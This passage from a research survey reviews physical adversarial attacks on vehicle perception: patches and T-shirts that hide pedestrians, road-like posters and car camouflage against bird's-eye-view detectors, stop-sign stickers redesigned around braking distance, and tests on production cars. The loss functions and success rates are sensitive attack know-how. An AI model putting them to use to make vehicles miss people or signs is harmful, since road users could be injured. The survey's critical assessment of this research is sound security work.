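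Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, made a patch that a person can hold in front of the body to hide from YOLOv2. Their loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{nps}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}+\max_i\hat C_i$$

The first term is a printability score like the one in RP2, but it uses only the distance from each colour to the nearest printable one. The second is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the later stop-sign attacks. The third is the highest objectness in the image, replacing the highest stop-sign probability used in those attacks. Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the "person" probability, or its product with objectness, but lowering objectness alone worked best. During training, they placed the patch on photographs of people at varying sizes, angles and brightness,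 a form of expectation over transformation.

*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) describes a patch that suppresses almost all of YOLOv3's detections, including those of objects far from the patch. An attacker with such a patch does not need to touch the sign or person they want the detector to miss.

A distant patch can have this effect because each output of a detector depends on a large part of the image, called its receptive field. A typical convolutional layer computes each value from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood in the previous layer. In the first layer, that neighbourhood covers 3 by 3 pixels. After the network halves its resolution five times, neighbouring values are 32 pixels apart in the original image, and each additional 3 by 3 layer widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. Ten such layers widen it by 640 pixels, the width of a common input size.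 In a transformer, attention connects distant parts of the image directly.

During training, a detector learns to use the surroundings of an object because this reduces mistakes. For example, a blurred shape is more likely to be a car if there is road beneath it. Distant pixels normally have little influence on a box, but a patch can increase that influence because the attacker can set its pixels to any values and choose them so that their small effects add up.

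Two papers from 2020 put adversarial patterns on clothing. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Zuxuan Wu, Lim and colleagues trained patterns to suppress objectness in several detectors, then tested them on printed posters and clothes. Cloth is harder to use than card because it folds and stretches as the wearer moves. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues included these deformations when training their pattern.

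### How to count a hidden pedestrian

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested these older patches, mostly on driving images. They argue that mAP overstates what a patch achieves. A patch on a pedestrian's chest often breaks one box into several smaller ones, perhaps one around the head and another around the legs. If none of them reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the original box, the pedestrian counts as missed, and each fragment also counts as a false detection. The mAP can therefore fall almost to zero even though the detector still puts boxes on every person, and a car would probably still brake for those partial boxes.

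Their alternative measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR), is the share of images in which at least one person has no overlapping box at all. The table shows results for patches made for YOLOv2. The researchers pasted each patch onto every person in photographs from eight collections, seven of them recorded from vehicles. They treated each detector's output on the unaltered photographs as correct, so the mAP without a patch is 100%.

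| Patch | PASR, YOLOv2 | PASR, YOLOv3 | PASR, Faster R-CNN | mAP, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 16.4% | 17.0% | 23.1% | 82.5% |
| Thys and colleagues, 2019 | 21.9% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 74.7% |
| Invisibility cloak, 2020 | 24.2% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 72.2% |
| Adversarial T-shirt, 2020 | 24.0% | 39.8% | 44.9% | 62.9% |
| T-SEA, 2023 | 67.2% | 36.2% | 26.0% | 53.4% |
| Cao and colleagues, 2025 | 71.3% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 27.0% |

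A random pattern hid a person in about one image in five, simply by covering part of the body. Against YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, the 2019 patch hid a person in only 5 percentage points more images. An attack can look much stronger when measured by mAP than by how often it hides a person. For example, the patch from T-SEA, a method that randomly varies a single surrogate model to imitate an ensemble, cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 53.4%, which suggests a successful transfer. But it hid a person entirely in only 3 percentage points more images than the random pattern did.

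PASR also has a weakness, because it rises with the number of people in an image. If a patch hid each person with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, PASR would be 10% for images of one person and 41% for images of five. PASR suits a car that must not miss anyone, but it does not measure the chance that a particular patch wearer goes undetected.

The choice of measure also affects the conclusion about image resolution. Researchers usually train patches on photographs about 600 pixels across, whereas the driving images in this study are 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide and a pedestrian fills less of the frame. Cao and colleagues say existing patches therefore work poorly on driving images. The mAP results for the T-SEA patch made for YOLOv2 support this. Averaged over seven other detectors, mAP was 52.2% on the driving images, compared with 31.6% on INRIA and 35.8% on COCO, the two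 low-resolution collections. By PASR, however, the patch worked better on the driving images, at 35.9%, compared with 24.5% on INRIA and 31.0% on COCO. Detectors may be more likely to miss small pedestrians completely and to detect large ones in fragments, or the driving images may contain more people. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

To make patches work better on driving images, Cao and colleagues made two changes to T-SEA. During training they placed half of the photographs, chosen at random, on a blank canvas of 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, so that people filled a smaller share of the image. They also replaced the objectness loss with one that takes account of the position of each box:

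$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\max_j\big[\hat C_j\cdot\hat p_j^{\text{person}}\cdot\mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_j,b_{\max})\big]$$

Here $b_{\max}$ is the box of the largest person in the image, usually the nearest, and the maximum is taken over the ten most confident candidates. The loss is small only if each candidate has a low score or lies away from that person. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, the two changes together raised PASR on driving images from 35.9% to 47.7%. Results on low-resolution images were mixed, and with YOLOv5 as the surrogate, the new patch did worse on both collections.

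They also tried the patch outdoors. A person stood still with an A4 print on the chest while a car approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h, with a phone filming from inside. YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLOv4, failed to detect the person for 2.3 seconds in a row, compared with 0.4 seconds for the 2019 patch and 0.3 seconds for T-SEA. The 2.3-second gap covered roughly the last four metres of the approach. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 30 centimetres, so any detection before the gap would have left ample room to stop. The test shows that the print can work on a real person, but a single slow approach gives little evidence about faster traffic.

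### Transfer between kinds of detector

Early evidence on transfer between detectors was limited. *TOG* showed it on one photograph, where some perturbations worked on other detectors and others failed. Cao and colleagues provide much more data. In the next table, the rows are the surrogates they used to make the patches and the columns are the detectors attacked. All figures are PASR, and an asterisk marks a patch tested on its own surrogate.

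| Surrogate | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | YOLO11 | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 50.2% | 31.2% | 35.7% | 45.1% | 47.5% | 42.2% |
| YOLOv4 | 41.3% | 25.7%* | 35.6% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 48.5% | 35.1% | 45.3%* | 46.7% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 54.6% | 34.5% | 48.0% | 48.9% | 56.0%* | 45.8% |
| SSD | 69.9% | 43.6% | 48.7% | 50.5% | 62.8% | 46.0% |
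| Random pattern | 17.0% | 18.2% | 22.1% | not given | 23.1% | not given |

Patches transferred from one-stage detectors to the two-stage Faster R-CNN about as well as they did between versions of YOLO. They also transferred to RT-DETRv2, a transformer detector, at rates between 33.9% and 46.0%. RT-DETRv2 normally uses a convolutional network to extract image features before the transformer processes them, which weakens this result as evidence of transfer to transformers. Without random-pattern results for RT-DETRv2 and YOLO11, it is also unclear how much of the effect comes from covering part of the body.

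Some detectors were more vulnerable to a patch made for another detector than to one made for them. The SSD patch was more effective against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN than the patches made for those detectors, and the patch made for YOLOv4 was the least effective of all against YOLOv4. A patch trained directly on the target should do at least as well as one trained on a surrogate, so the training on YOLOv4 probably converged on a poor pattern. A manufacturer that tests its detector only with patches made for that detector could therefore underestimate the risk. YOLOv4 was also the hardest target for all five surrogates in the table.

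### Several cameras and one map

Many newer driving systems combine the images from all their cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid of features representing the ground around the car from above. The detector then finds objects in this grid and estimates each one's position and size in metres, as well as its heading.

Detectors commonly fill the grid in one of two ways. BEVDet estimates a depth for every image location and uses it to project the features onto the ground. For each grid cell, BEVFormer uses attention to collect features from the matching places in the images. BEVDet4D adds information from earlier frames to BEVDet. All three are single-sensor detectors.

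Neighbouring views overlap at the edges, so a vehicle there appears in two images that feed the same cells. This makes the attack harder, because the pattern has to work from two angles at once. A flat patch on a door might face one camera squarely and be almost edge-on to the other. If the pattern fails in one image, the detector may still find the vehicle from that image.

But the shared map also helps the attacker, because detection and segmentation (here, labelling which cells contain vehicles) use the same features. A pattern that corrupts a few cells can therefore disrupt both tasks. When two cameras see a vehicle, a pattern that covers all of it can affect both images. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which the detector misses a car that two cameras can see. The paper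 does not give a separate success rate for such cases, so how much protection overlapping views provide remains unknown.

### Posters that look like road

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, carried out an appearing attack on BEV detectors with posters that lie flat on the road and resemble asphalt. An earlier poster, by a group that included some of the same researchers, also made detectors report a vehicle that was not there, but its bright abstract pattern was easy to see.

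The researchers photographed roads from a drone and cut out more than 2,000 pieces, each about the size of a vehicle. They then trained a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a poster. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell the generator's posters from the real road pieces. The generator's loss combines two aims:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}+\lambda\,J\big(F(R(x,G(n),t)),\,y^*\big)$$

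The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the poster as real road. In the second term, $G(n)$ is the poster made from random numbers $n$, and $R$ draws it into the photograph $x$ at position $t$ with the correct perspective. $F$ is the detector, $J$ is its ordinary training loss, and $y^*$ is a false vehicle at the poster's position. A second stage keeps the generator fixed and adjusts $n$ for one scene.

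In the digital tests, a computer drew the posters into real street photographs from nuScenes, a public collection recorded by a car with six cameras. Each poster measured 2 by 4 metres and lay 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. Each detector underwent 2,000 trials, each with one placement in one frame. The attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within a set distance of the poster's centre. A detector's backbone is the part that extracts features from the images. ResNet50 is a convolutional backbone, and Swin is a transformer backbone.

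| Detector and backbone | Random pattern, within 2 m | Photo of a vehicle, within 2 m | Road-style poster, within 2 m | Road-style poster, within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 23.3% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 28.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 17.7% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 15.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 8.2% |
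| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 8.9% |

An ordinary picture of a vehicle, laid flat on the road, fooled BEVDet4D with a ResNet50 backbone almost as often as the road-like adversarial poster did. Using such a picture requires no knowledge of the detector, though a driver would notice it. The earlier bright poster succeeded much more often than either, at rates from 82.6% to 92.7%, so making the poster look like road makes the attack considerably less effective. Wang and colleagues scored the poster's resemblance to road by comparing image features in a neural network, but did not test whether drivers notice the poster.

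The high rates also depend on favourable conditions. The detectors counted any object with a confidence above 0.1, a low threshold that admits many doubtful detections. The second stage tuned each poster to the frame the researchers tested it in. Posters taken straight from the generator, which are closer to what an attacker could print in advance, succeeded in 23.4% of trials against BEVDet with ResNet50.

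To measure transfer, Wang and colleagues generated 500 posters without the second stage and kept the ten that worked best on the surrogate. Posters made for BEVDet with a Swin backbone fooled BEVDet4D in 25.5% of trials when it had the same backbone, but in 10.5% when it had ResNet50. The lowest rate within the BEVDet family was 8.5%. Between BEVFormer and BEVDet, the rate fell as low as 2.4%. That is close to the 1.2% to 1.5% measured with no poster, when the detector sometimes found a real object near the chosen spot. Wang and colleagues suggest that posters for the two families exploit different features, because BEVDet estimates depth explicitly and BEVFormer does not.

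The researchers then printed a poster on banner fabric and filmed it with a single front camera. They had to train a new detector for that camera, so the experiment did not test the six-camera detectors or any commercial system. The poster produced a false object in 170 of 344 cases (49.4%) in sunlight, 28.3% of cases in shade and 19.5% indoors. Wrinkles (40.2%) and partial covering (43.8%) lowered the rate less than shade or indoor light did, probably because the pattern of subtle greys relies on accurate colour. The researchers did not test at night or in rain, where they expect the poster to do poorly.

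### Camouflage for a whole car

Lyu and colleagues worked on the opposite goal, hiding a real car by covering its entire body with a pattern. They first built pairs of scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, that were identical except that one contained the target car and the other did not. The attack compares the two BEV grids and changes the paint until the grid with the car resembles the one without it:

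$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big|B_{\text{adv},i}-B_{\text{no},i}\big|$$

$B_{\text{adv}}$ and $B_{\text{no}}$ are the features with and without the camouflaged car. The mask $M$ selects the part of the grid within 15 metres of the car's distance and 15 degrees of its direction. A differentiable renderer draws the same paint correctly in all six camera images, and a total variation term keeps the pattern smooth.

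The mask was essential because the car affects only about 3% of the grid, and without the mask the rest of the grid swamped the useful gradient. BEVFormer's average precision (AP) for the car was 0.618 with normal paint, 0.612 with camouflage trained without the mask and 0.191 with the full method. Camouflage trained to lower the detection scores directly reduced AP only to 0.564. That effect is surprisingly small, given how well score-based attacks work on ordinary detectors, and may partly reflect how the researchers set up the comparison.

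The simulated tests used 500 rendered samples of an Audi E-Tron. The camouflage reduced the AP of four other versions of BEVFormer, used as black-box targets, from 0.514–0.750 to 0.285–0.381. It also roughly halved the overlap between the area that three segmentation models of different designs labelled as vehicle and the true area. CNCA, the strongest earlier camouflage in most of these tests, left BEVFormer's AP at 0.567, but CNCA was designed for detectors that work on single images, and Lyu and colleagues did not adapt it.

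Rendered scenes differ enough from real ones to affect these figures. The BEVFormer model, trained on real photographs, had an AP of 0.309 on the simulated car before the researchers gave it extra training on rendered images. The camouflage also worked unevenly. In a separate test at different positions, AP averaged 0.253, but was 0.641 for a car 15 metres away in one direction and 0.001 at 40 metres in the same direction. Each of these figures is based on 40 samples.

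For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and filmed the car with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They collected 150 samples each of the car in normal paint, with CNCA and with the new camouflage. The success rate is the share of cars detected in normal paint that the detector missed with the pattern.

| Pattern | BEVFormer-base | BEVFormer-small | BEVDet | BEVDet, second version |
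|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNCA | 30.0% | 29.5% | 42.8% | 35.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 49.6% | 47.0% | 64.4% | 42.1% |

The test had no control with an arbitrary conspicuous pattern, so part of the effect may come from the car's unusual appearance. A detection counted only if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. As Cao and colleagues found for pedestrians, an object can count as hidden under this kind of rule when the detector has found it but placed the box slightly wrong.

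Still, the camouflage made for BEVFormer worked at least as well on one version of BEVDet, whereas road posters hardly transferred between the two families. The camouflage was meant to hide a car and the posters to make one appear, which may explain much of the difference. A hiding attack can disrupt the evidence for a car in almost any way, but an appearing attack has to produce the features that a particular network associates with a vehicle. In the ImageNet experiments of 2016, changes meant to cause any wrong label similarly transferred far more readily than those meant to cause a chosen one. If this pattern holds for detectors in general, an attacker without access to a car's detector would find it easier to hide a real vehicle than to make a false one appear.

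## 2019 to 2026: from missed detections to driving errors

A detector's mistake becomes a driving error only if the tracker, planner and controller act on it. Researchers usually measure component-level success, the share of frames or images in which the detector fails. System-level success means the vehicle does something wrong, such as running a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that earlier papers on hiding road objects from detectors had measured only component-level success. Some tests on production cars had looked at the vehicle's behaviour, but most of those tests fooled something other than the object detector.

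### Early tests on production cars

In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab stuck a few small squares on the road at an intersection. A Tesla Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, followed them as if they were a lane line and steered into the oncoming lane. The squares fooled the lane detector, which traces lines rather than drawing boxes around objects.

In 2020 the security company McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas detected the sign but read the number as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate. A newer Mobileye camera did not make this error in limited tests.

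Also in 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a person onto the road, and a Tesla slowed down for it. Projected speed limit signs fooled a Mobileye unit. These "phantoms" were recognisable pictures rather than computed patterns, and the object detector and sign reader failed to tell the flat images from a real person and a real sign.

*PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency vehicle lights disturb driver-assistance cameras, lists other tests that used infrared light, laser beams and printed patches against real systems. It also cites a review's argument that results for detectors tested in isolation might not apply to real driver-assistance systems.

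### Stop signs in a simulated drive

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested that argument on stop signs. They chose RP2, the sticker method from 2017, and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They printed the attacked signs at full size, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from distances of 45 to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine bands and measured how often the detector found the sign, using at least 400 frames for each band.

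They then fed these rates into a driving simulator. The simulator supplied the sign's position, and in each frame it randomly dropped the detection with the probability measured for that distance. The rest of the system worked normally, with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

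| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames with no detection | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

None of the attacks caused a violation, because the tracker had always started tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. With Apollo's settings, a tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If the detector misses the sign in 9.6% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in all of six given frames is less than one in a million. If an attack hid the sign in 90% of frames, that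 chance would be 53%.

The averages in the table also exaggerate the strength of some attacks. RP2's 71.2% is the mean of the nine distance bands, and in the five furthest, YOLOv2 never detected an unaltered sign either. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives 66.4%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

The simulation favoured the car in two ways. It treated misses as independent, but real misses tend to come in runs, so a real tracker would lose the sign more often at the same average miss rate. It also assumed that the car braked hard. In another test at 35 mph with YOLOv5, FTE caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. Stopping from 35 mph at this gentler rate takes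 about 36 metres, and FTE hid the sign in 96.1% of frames between 30 and 35 metres.

### Planning the attack around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole vehicle. Earlier methods had optimised the pattern over a range of sign sizes, giving every size in the image equal weight. A car approaching at a steady speed does not see every size equally often. If $L$ is the real width of the sign, $D$ its distance and $f$ the camera's focal length, the width $s$ in the image and the number of frames $F$ recorded so far satisfy

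$$s=\frac{Lf}{D},\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the frame rate and $v$ the car's speed. The sign is about 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is about 60 pixels wide. The redesigned attack therefore weights each size by $1/s^2$.

The second change limits the distances at which the pattern has to work. A car closer than its braking distance cannot stop at the line even if it detects the sign, and beyond a certain distance the detector would miss even an ordinary sign. The attacker only needs to hide the sign between those two distances, and a pattern made for fewer distances can work better at each one. In a simulated test, an RP2 pattern made for sign widths of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 68.3% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, while one made for widths of 30 to 416 pixels hid it in none.

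The next table compares the original and redesigned attacks. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign, so YOLOv2 appears only at 25 mph.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
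| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 72%, which the paper rounds to an increase of "around 70%". The new size weighting alone reached 20%, and the new distance range alone reached 28%. The 10% figure for YOLOv5 also required an extra penalty to smooth the pattern.

The attacks raised the detector's average miss rate much less than they raised the rate of violations. For YOLOv5, the average miss rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations at 35 mph went from none to every run. The attacker had shifted the misses to the distances where the car has to decide how to respond. These were white-box attacks, so the results do not show how well an attacker without access to the model could do against a production car.

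Stop signs may also have been an unusually hard target. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation with the adversarial T-shirt from 2020. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average with the original pattern, and in 82% with the redesigned version. They gave no collision rate for a plain T-shirt, so some of the collisions may have been due to the detectors' ordinary limits rather than the pattern.

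### Four production cars

Much of the same group then tested cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They did not name the models, under an agreement with the manufacturers. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, so there were five functions to attack.

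The researchers reproduced three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and generated patterns for each with two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six patterns to test on each function, or 30 combinations of pattern and function. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver would need it.

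In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. The other two combinations succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. That car detected the stop sign in every run with the other four patterns, and none of the six patterns fooled its speed-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the three original papers. FTE, which its inventors had reported as working on one unnamed car, failed on all four cars.

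The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. The original papers tested research models and mostly counted frames, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues counted whole approaches. The low speed also gave the camera far more chances to detect the sign, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The researchers checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display, not whether the car braked. Still, 28 failures out of 30 are strong evidence that a pattern made for a public model will usually fail to hide a sign from an unfamiliar car.

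### Signs that the car remembers

Part of the reason may be how these cars store signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that place. The researchers call this design spatial memorization.

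Sign memory makes hiding harder and appearing easier. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could memorise it. To create a false one, it has to succeed only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two measures of system-level success:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{HA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{AA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

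Here $d$ is the distance from which the detector would normally find the sign, and this distance is divided into $n$ bands. In band $i$, the hiding attack succeeds in a share $f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{HA}}$ of the frames and the appearing attack in a share $f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{AA}}$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ separate chances to do so. The exponent is this number divided evenly among the bands.

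For example, if a sign is visible from 30 metres and a car approaches at 10 metres per second, the sign is in view for 3 seconds. With a memorising time of 0.3 seconds, that is ten moments. This example assumes that the moments are independent and equally difficult for the attacker, which real moments are not. A hiding attack must work at all ten, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. An appearing attack must work at least once, so one that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

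The result depends heavily on $t$, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car tests show only that one second is enough. In the example, the hiding attack succeeds 73% of the time if $t$ is one second, which gives three moments, but only 0.2% of the time if $t$ is 0.05 seconds, which gives 60. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over this range of times and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

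| White-box hiding attack | Average success per frame | System-level success (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, and one such gap is enough for the car to memorise the sign. When the researchers transferred the three attacks to six other detectors, average success was 39.1% measured per frame but 12.6% by the new measure. SIB also has an appearing version, which transferred with 64.2% success, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version. Hiding is usually the easier attack on images alone, but the car's memory can make it the harder one for road signs. That memory is tied to a location, so it does not protect moving vehicles and pedestrians in the same way.

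Memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures. The one car without memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the car whose stop-sign function failed had it. The patterns probably transferred poorly to the detectors in most of the cars, so memory had few errors to correct.

### False signs on the dashboard

A newer test suggests that appearing attacks work better on production cars, as they should if they have the advantage. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made false signs with a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions. Their method, DiffSign, uses one loss to steer the model towards pictures that YOLOv5 detects as a particular sign, and a second to keep out giveaways such as the word "STOP". Without the first loss, the pictures passed as stop signs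 in 0.9% of simulated cases, compared with more than 80% for the full method, so the attack relied on more than a general resemblance to a sign.

The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres across and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each arrangement. They moved the cars away between runs to clear any stored sign. The dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. As in the earlier study, an observer read the display, and the paper reports no change in how the cars drove.

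Ma and colleagues tested in simulation whether a false sign would make a car stop. The car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten runs, but never for pictures made by three earlier attacks, including SIB. The SIB picture started working only when the car was about 15 metres away, too late to affect its decision, whereas the DiffSign picture worked from 30 metres. This is a limit of the SysAA measure, which counts a false detection at any distance as a success, even if it comes too late to matter.

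In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the DiffSign picture looked like something they might see in daily life, so many passers-by might notice something odd.

### Models that drive straight from the image

Some newer systems replace the separate detector and tracker with an end-to-end driving model, which takes in sensor data and returns a planned path or steering and braking commands. An attacker has no list of detected objects to erase, but the car may also lack a tracker that ignores brief mistakes. Four studies from 2026 tested such models or similar ones, mostly in the CARLA simulator. Their main figures are high, but their controls and broader tests make the attacks' effects much less certain.

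Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to make a car stop by putting a picture of a red camellia with a hidden stop-sign pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts. They tested it on SimLingo, which uses a language model to interpret camera images and was the only one of the 27 driving agents available to them that handled stop signs properly. The car never stopped for a false sign when one pedestrian wore the whole picture, or when two stood still wearing half each. It stopped in five of ten runs when the two walked alongside it and kept the halves lined up for its camera.

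The controls weaken that result. The car stopped in three runs out of ten with the plain flower picture on the two walking pedestrians, and in one out of ten with ordinary shirts. Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses for other comparisons, gives a p-value of about 0.65 for five stops against three and 0.14 for five against one, so the differences could easily be chance. The pattern succeeded 32.57% of the time on YOLOv5, the surrogate, compared with 0.66% for the plain flower, but ten runs are too few to show that it also made a difference with the driving model.

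Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three models that describe the road in words and recommend an action. They placed patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard, where an attacker might buy or hijack advertising space. They had no access to gradients, so they tried small random changes, kept the direction that worked best and repeated this for about 6,000 queries per patch. One patch was designed to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and the other to make it recommend turning right towards a concrete barrier.

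The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with a baseline of 3.8% to 6.3%. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average. At one frame every half second, that is roughly three to four seconds, so a filter that ignores brief errors would not have removed them. But Fernandez and colleagues counted frames with dangerous recommendations, not collisions.

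*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measures how well two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, complete a route when only their camera images are disturbed. The researchers simulated blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and false objects added to the image file. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or traffic offence. Continuous blur cut the score from 100 to 0.13 for Transfuser and from 74.24 to 1.47 for Interfuser.

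All runs used a single route of 1,130 metres, and the weaker attacks gave erratic results. Strong interference in every frame stopped Transfuser almost at once. Interference in every fourth frame had no effect on the score, yet in every eleventh frame it cut the score to 21.6. Interfuser did better under some attacks than with clean images, because its cautious safety controller had made it run out of time on the undisturbed drive. The study shows that severely corrupted camera images can cause driving failures, but it provides little evidence about printed patterns, which change only a small part of the scene.

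*Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test patches on four planners that choose among possible paths. On one recording, the patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four. A patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate, so a high success rate does not necessarily mean that an attack makes the car more dangerous. Across the wider set of recordings, the collision patch lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, which shows that an attack can look far stronger in one chosen scene than it does on average.

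### Overstated danger or unfinished attacks

These results may mean that the earlier papers overstated the danger. They measured how many frames a detector missed a stop sign in, but a car can still stop if its detector misses the sign in half of them. The simulated drives of 2023 and the production-car tests of 2024 support this interpretation for the attacks as published. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) points out that attack studies also largely overlook the protection provided by emergency braking, lane-departure warnings and the human driver.

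The other interpretation is that attackers had not yet designed their attacks for the whole vehicle. The strongest evidence is the redesigned stop-sign attacks, which used the same basic methods and detectors as before but caused violations in most runs. Tracking and sign memory had protected the cars because the attackers ignored them. Neither was designed to resist an attacker, and a pattern that works at the right distances can in principle get past both.

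The evidence favours the second reading for attackers who can inspect the detector, and the first for those who cannot and want to hide a sign. No study described here tests a redesigned hiding attack on a production car. False signs are the more immediate problem for cars with sign memory, because attackers who had not seen inside two production systems got both to display false signs in nearly every run. Some car models only show the driver a symbol in response, while others may adjust their speed.

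### Misuse on public roads

Researchers staged every attack in this section. They justify the work by what an attacker could do, and cite no documented case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial pattern against a vehicle on a public road.

That does not prove that nobody has tried. If a sticker makes a car run a stop sign, the result looks like an ordinary missed detection, and investigators would have to keep the camera images and examine the sign to tell the difference. Few people might use adversarial patterns even if the patterns worked reliably, because removing or covering a sign is much easier.

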